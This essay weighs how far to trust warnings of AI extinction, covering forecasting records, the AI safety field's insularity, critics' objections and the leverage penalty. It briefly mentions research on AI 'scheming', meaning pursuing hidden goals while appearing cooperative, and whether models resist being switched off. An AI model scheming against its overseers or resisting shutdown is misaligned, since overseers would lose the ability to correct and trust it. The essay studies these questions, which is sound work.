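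Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked the examples, and later explained that they were the first that came to mind. He also conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. The examples therefore don't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. But Yudkowsky has twice wrongly expected a world-changing technology within about ten years, which is a reason to discount his confidence, though not to ignore his arguments.

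Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that anyone who develops new ideas will have a mixed record, while people who never make bold claims keep a clean one. He would rather correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, perhaps by halving his probabilities, and then take his outlook more seriously than almost anyone else's.

This is good advice for deciding which ideas to study, but it is harder to follow when dividing money between dangers. Someone who is 50% sure that AI will kill everybody should value other work against extinction, such as work on pandemics, at half of what it would otherwise be worth. At 99.99%, a figure that Rohin Shah attributed to Yudkowsky in the same discussion, that work is worth one ten-thousandth as much as it would otherwise be. Halving the 99.99% brings the work back to about half its full value, so a funder who defers to Yudkowsky has to know how far to correct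 his estimate.

Prominent sceptics have made bad predictions too, though the two examples here are as cherry-picked as Garfinkel's. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that no language model trained on text alone, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like this. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

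### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

A fairer comparison needs forecasts that many people made in advance on the same questions. The 2022 persuasion tournament provides some, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more.

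| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists' forecasts made these four results 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65, but that assumes the results are independent, and the same general improvement in language models underlies all four. If they are treated as one event, the specialists' forecasts made it only about three times as likely.

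Superforecasters and specialists both expected far too much from green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so neither group was cautious about technology in general. Those machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among specialists.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 questions, but superforecasters were less accurate on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. These results weaken a common argument for the sceptics, that superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI (0.38%) deserves more trust than specialists' (3%) because superforecasters are better at forecasting.

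In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano records that he put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Yudkowsky won when OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight (16 ÷ 8). Christiano thought a smaller change would be reasonable because neither man had considered the question very carefully. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability higher than 16%. If so, Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's but not better than most of the field's.

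The selection of problems also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved.

Forecasters seem to have improved since 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares another set of median forecasts with AI models' scores on five difficult tests. The forecasts were right or fairly close on four tests and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, which tests hacking skills.

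### Right about speed, right about extinction

The chance that AI causes extinction is the chance that people build a sufficiently powerful AI multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. Fast progress is evidence about the first number. Suppose a superforecaster estimated the risk at 0.38% by giving a 50% chance that such an AI would be built this century and a 0.76% chance that it would then kill everyone. If she became certain that it would be built, her estimate would rise only to 0.76%, still well below the specialists' 3%.

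The tournament results fit this. Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about extinction by 2100, whether from AI or another cause.

Heidy Khlaaf thinks the extinction claim isn't scientific. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. In a CNN story that Scripps News carried in September 2026, she says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argues that laws need a chain of physical evidence, and that people who appeal to an unimaginably clever machine skip the difficult steps, such as how it would get a virus made and spread.

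Nate Soares replies that the details don't matter, because a machine that can improve itself would think of methods that people cannot. This may be true, but it makes Khlaaf's objection harder to answer. An opponent who shows that AI couldn't seize nuclear weapons, or couldn't run a laboratory, has refuted only one of an unlimited number of methods.

Events can do little to settle disagreements about extinction risk. Suppose Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. After ten years without extinction, she should still give Hubinger a 47% chance of having been right. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

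Bolder claims are easier to check. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg 2026) reports that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20% chance of misaligned AI making normal life impossible within a year. One quiet year would lower the same observer's confidence in that claim from 50% to 44%, a larger drop than ten quiet years would cause for Hubinger's claim. Wennerberg also mentions a forecast by the AI Futures Project that AI will match a research employee at an AI company during 2027. That forecast could clearly fail, and anyone who relied on it would then have to explain why.

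Khlaaf's standard is too strict if it rules out all claims of this kind. No single event can refute a probability between 0% and 100%, such as a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain. We trust weather forecasters because we can check their forecasts over hundreds of days, but extinction could happen only once. The sceptic's estimate of 0.1% can't be checked that way either. Both sides can still make predictions about earlier steps, such as whether models resist being switched off, but predictions on which they clearly disagree can be hard to find. Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a short-term prediction that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano did not, and couldn't find a clear one.

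### What Karnofsky objected to

Holden Karnofsky raised the problem of insularity in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. He had three main objections to its reasoning:

- The institute wanted to give a very powerful AI a goal that theory had shown to be safe, but a small mistake in the theory could be disastrous.
- It overlooked "tool AI", which would work out a plan and show it to a person, as a satnav suggests a route, without carrying it out.
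- Its picture of the future needed many separate things to be true at once.

He was harder on the organisation itself. He wrote that its members seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but that they had few impressive endorsements from outsiders and had passed up chances to prove themselves on something others could check.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, accepted much of the criticism of how it worked. Yudkowsky replied that a tool clever enough to plan for the whole world might be dangerous too, because people couldn't properly check its plans. AI companies have since weakened Karnofsky's second objection by building agents that act on their own, because customers want the work done for them.

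Karnofsky later came to believe MIRI's warning about the danger but still doubted the quality of its research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and published an unflattering assessment with the grant. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that MIRI had made limited progress and that its main line of research had little potential compared with others. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million the next year, after an outside reviewer praised one of MIRI's papers.

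Garfinkel credits Karnofsky for publishing an analysis of why he had been dismissive. A critic of insularity would add that Karnofsky had joined the circle he once assessed from outside. Open Philanthropy's notice of its 2017 grant to OpenAI disclosed that he shared a house with Christiano and Dario Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister. His friends may have persuaded him with good arguments, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they did.

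### Shared forums, funders and friends

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the field as an "epistemic culture". The idea comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who spent years observing how physicists and biologists in their laboratories decide what they know. The paper examines four of the AI safety community's activities: running web forums and offering career advice, making forecasts about AI, writing research papers, and holding prize competitions.

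They argue that several overlapping movements have become one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the same forums. At each step, the same community tells her what matters and supplies the evidence for it. Large donors sped up the community's growth. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed a great deal of money to such causes, and the community survived his company's collapse soon afterwards.

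Ahmed and colleagues aimed to describe the AI safety community in depth and did not study its rivals closely, so they cannot show that it is more closed than, for example, the AI ethics community. Physicists also train their own students, read their own journals and award their own prizes. Showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require evidence that it does these things with less outside checking than other fields.

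Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* offers some evidence that the field is insular. The magazine's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. To join the Alignment Forum, one of the field's main places to publish, researchers must gain the trust of existing members, and working in the field professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for avoiding ordinary machine-learning conferences. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

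Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what calculations go on inside a model, ignore the existing literature and rediscover known methods. The charge is fairly easy to check, and it suggests wasted effort more than false conclusions.

A more serious charge concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. A 2025 paper by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute compares this research with work on ape language. In the 1970s several teams believed they had taught apes to use sign language, until Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee and concluded that it had mostly been imitating its trainers. The paper warns that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect AI to be dangerous may read too much into a model's behaviour, though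 it does not dismiss the danger. Former members of the AI-risk groups helped to build the institute, so the field can evidently produce its own critics.

The field's defenders say it has to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. That delay is a real drawback if dangerous AI is a few years away. But outside reviewers would be useful partly for checking that forecast, so the field can't use it as a reason to skip them.

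Because of these ties, ten organisations that agree about the danger may amount to only two or three independent opinions. Also, if only researchers who find the argument convincing join the field, its members will agree however weak the argument is.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than others did and placed less value on research with human subjects. Since 71% of those surveyed worked in universities, this pattern seems as typical of computer scientists in general as of AI-risk groups.

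### Objections to methods, money and ideology

Carla Zoe Cremer, at FHI in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, at a similar centre in Cambridge, criticised their own field in a December 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach", which most people do not share, dominates the study of existential risk. On this approach, the worst thing about extinction is that it would prevent an enormous, technologically advanced future. They also criticise the field's vague definitions and its use of probabilities that rest on little more than opinion. They want a wider range of people to decide which risks are acceptable, and more study of what makes societies vulnerable.

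Cremer wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly out of fear that funders would cut off the authors or their institutions. This is evidence that researchers feared the funders, though not that the funders would have punished anyone, but fear alone can keep criticism out of print. In 2022 the effective altruism movement offered $100,000 in prizes in a contest for criticism of itself. Few movements do this, although the organisers chose the judges.

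The complaint about utopian values weakens the warning about AI less. People with no interest in settling other galaxies still don't want AI to kill them and their children. Those values matter more when funders compare extinction with poverty or climate change, because Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives then dominates every calculation.

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the ambition to build general AI to seven linked movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. Google had earlier forced Gebru out in a dispute over a paper about language models. They argued that the people who promise paradise from AI and the people who fear extinction share an ideology. In their account, both groups assume that a godlike machine is possible and distract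 attention from the harm that AI companies already do. Gebru and Torres would like engineers to build systems with a narrow, defined purpose, which they can test properly.

Part of this history is sound. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. But a link to eugenics doesn't make an idea false. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, criticised an earlier version of the argument for treating a loose set of quarrelling movements almost as a conspiracy. The theory also doesn't easily explain Hinton and Bengio, who came to worry about AI risk late and through their own research. In practice, Gebru and Torres are quite close to the groups they criticise, since MIRI also wants everyone to stop trying to build general AI.

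Bo and colleagues say that AI safety has expanded in response to such criticism and now includes more work on governance and on how systems fail in their social setting.

### A proposed code

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University suggests a remedy that researchers could adopt without changing their friends or their philosophy. Navaie starts by observing that most AI research shows what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what a system will not do, even rarely. A 99.9% success rate is strong evidence that a system can do a task but weak evidence that it is safe, because the danger may lie in the other 0.1%.

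His code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Reviewers would rate each paper at one of three levels on each principle. Researchers could use a four-step scale to limit disclosure when details are commercially secret or could help someone cause harm. The code certifies how well researchers have documented a claim, not that any AI is safe.

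Navaie tried out some of the ideas on ten papers about aligning AI with human wishes.

| Practice | Papers that did it |
|---|---|
| Stated remaining risks or limitations | 9 of 10 |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 |
| Met the standard for transparency | 1 of 10 |
| Met the standard for complete reporting | 1 of 10 |
| Cited independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 |

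The zero is weaker evidence against safety research than it looks. With only ten papers, the true rate could be as high as 28%, and Navaie scored them all himself. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of its own work, because nobody could have started one before it came out. A better test would check a few years later whether anyone had repeated each paper's work. Navaie is preparing a larger study with a second scorer, but without a matching sample from ordinary machine learning, it still won't show whether safety research is worse.

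The code would do little about the social ties, because reviewers from the same circle could give each other high scores. Navaie acknowledges that a group adopting it alone would be at a disadvantage against faster rivals. The code would work best if funders required it, which would be easy to arrange in a field with so few funders.

### The most influential century

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, made the objection about self-importance precise by asking whether people now live at the most influential time in history. He measures a time's influence by how much good resources could do if someone used them then instead of saving them for later. Many people in his movement believed the present was exceptional, mainly because of AI.

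MacAskill argues that we should start out sceptical. Suppose that civilisation lasts for 10,000 centuries. If we knew nothing about our own century, the chance that it was the most influential would be 1 in 10,000. Now suppose we find evidence that is 1,000 times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in any other. The probability becomes

1,000 / (1,000 + 9,999) ≈ 9%.

So the claim is probably false even given very strong evidence for it, and an argument about AI that seems convincing is surely weaker evidence than that. Over many centuries, plenty of people will have met plausible arguments that their own time was special. MacAskill adds that knowledge keeps growing, so later generations will probably understand better than we do how to use whatever influence they have.

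Toby Ord, then a colleague of his at Oxford, objected that if the future is open-ended, we should give earlier times a higher prior probability than later ones, instead of picking an end date and treating every century alike. An event that settles humanity's future can happen only once, and if each century has some chance of it, it will probably come early. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n centuries without it. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives this century a chance of about 1 in 2,000.

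That is five times MacAskill's figure. Starting the count in 1945, when people first had a weapon that might end civilisation, leaves no completed centuries and raises the estimate to 1 in 2. The rule does not determine when to start. That depends on whether nuclear weapons and AI really changed the situation, which the two sides were already disputing.

A dissenting group needs only a decent chance of affecting one serious danger, whether or not it lives in the most influential century. MacAskill himself later argued, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), that the present is unusually influential.

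### One in N

The leverage penalty applies similar reasoning to individuals. In 2007, Yudkowsky posed a puzzle about a stranger who demands five dollars and claims magical power over the lives of an astronomical number of people. However unlikely the claim, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Hanson suggested a solution, which Yudkowsky later named the leverage penalty. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the prior probability of being in that position should fall as the number of people affected rises.

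Take a world of eight billion people. If some of them each hold decisive influence over 1,000 others, and no two hold it over the same people, there can be at most eight million such deciders. A random person therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one. In general, the prior chance of deciding the fate of N people is roughly 1/N. (If five people share a decision, the chance is nearer 5/N.)

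The low prior chance of being decisive cancels the argument from large stakes. Before looking at any evidence, a researcher who might affect Bostrom's 10^16 future people has about a 1 in 10^16 chance of being the one who decides their fate, so she should expect to save about one person. The result is the same for any other number of people, because the chance falls in proportion as the number rises.

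But she knows when she is alive and what her job is, and those two facts remove most of the penalty. If whoever decides the fate of all those people is alive today, her chance of being that person rises to 1 in eight billion. If that person is also one of 1,000 researchers who work on the danger, as she is, it rises to 1 in 1,000. It remains doubtful whether anyone alive today can decide the matter, and whether that person would be a researcher.

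If people treat themselves as random members of the human race, using the calendar to show that they were born early also gives them evidence that the race will end sooner. Suppose there will be either 2 × 10^11 or 10^16 people in all. The eight billion now alive are 4% of the smaller total and less than a millionth of the larger, so living now is 50,000 times as likely if the future is short. Someone who first thought the two totals equally likely should then put the probability of the larger total at about 1 in 50,000. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. It brings back much of the penalty in another form, since the researcher may well be influential but has far fewer future people to save.

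Many philosophers reject the doomsday argument. One common reply is that a person is more likely to exist if there are more people, and this exactly offsets the evidence that being early gives for humanity ending soon. People who accept that reply can still hold that the stakes are large, but they have to explain why they should consider themselves random members of humanity when calculating the penalty.

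Yudkowsky also worried that, with a large enough N, no observation in a lifetime could overcome the penalty. A person would have to keep denying her influence even while watching herself use it. As a young man, Stanislav Petrov had no reason to expect that he would one night have to judge whether American missiles were on their way. Once the alarm sounded, it would have been foolish of him to conclude that he probably wasn't in that position because so few people ever are.

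### The appeal of being needed

People often make a weaker argument that sounds similar but doesn't concern how many people can be influential. They argue that anyone would enjoy believing that the world depended on them, so AI-risk researchers have a motive to believe in their own importance, and their belief is poorer evidence than it would otherwise be. Wennerberg, who makes a version of this argument, accepts that the researchers are sincere but suspects that they find the idea of fighting a machine army thrilling and an ordinary future in which nobody builds superintelligence dull. He declines to judge whether their predictions are true.

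A suspicion like this justifies a modest discount to the researchers' warnings. If an observer thinks that enjoying alarming conclusions makes researchers twice as likely to reach them on poor evidence, she should roughly double her estimate of their false alarms. In the earlier example, where 1% of dismissed dangers were real, that would lower the chance that a warning was right from 14% to about 7%. The leverage penalty, by contrast, can reduce a probability by a factor of ten billion. Critics sometimes move from the modest discount to the severe one without noticing that they need a different argument for it.

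People also have motives to play down the risk. Staff at AI companies own shares that would lose value if governments stopped the research, and almost everyone would rather believe that their children will grow up. Garfinkel worries more specifically that pioneers become attached to their theories, and that they may have been early partly because they were too confident to wait for the evidence. This concern applies much more to Yudkowsky than to latecomers like Bengio.

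In 2024, MIRI announced that its own research would probably fail. People who mainly wanted to feel indispensable would be unlikely to say that, though being the ones who foresaw a catastrophe may bring some satisfaction.
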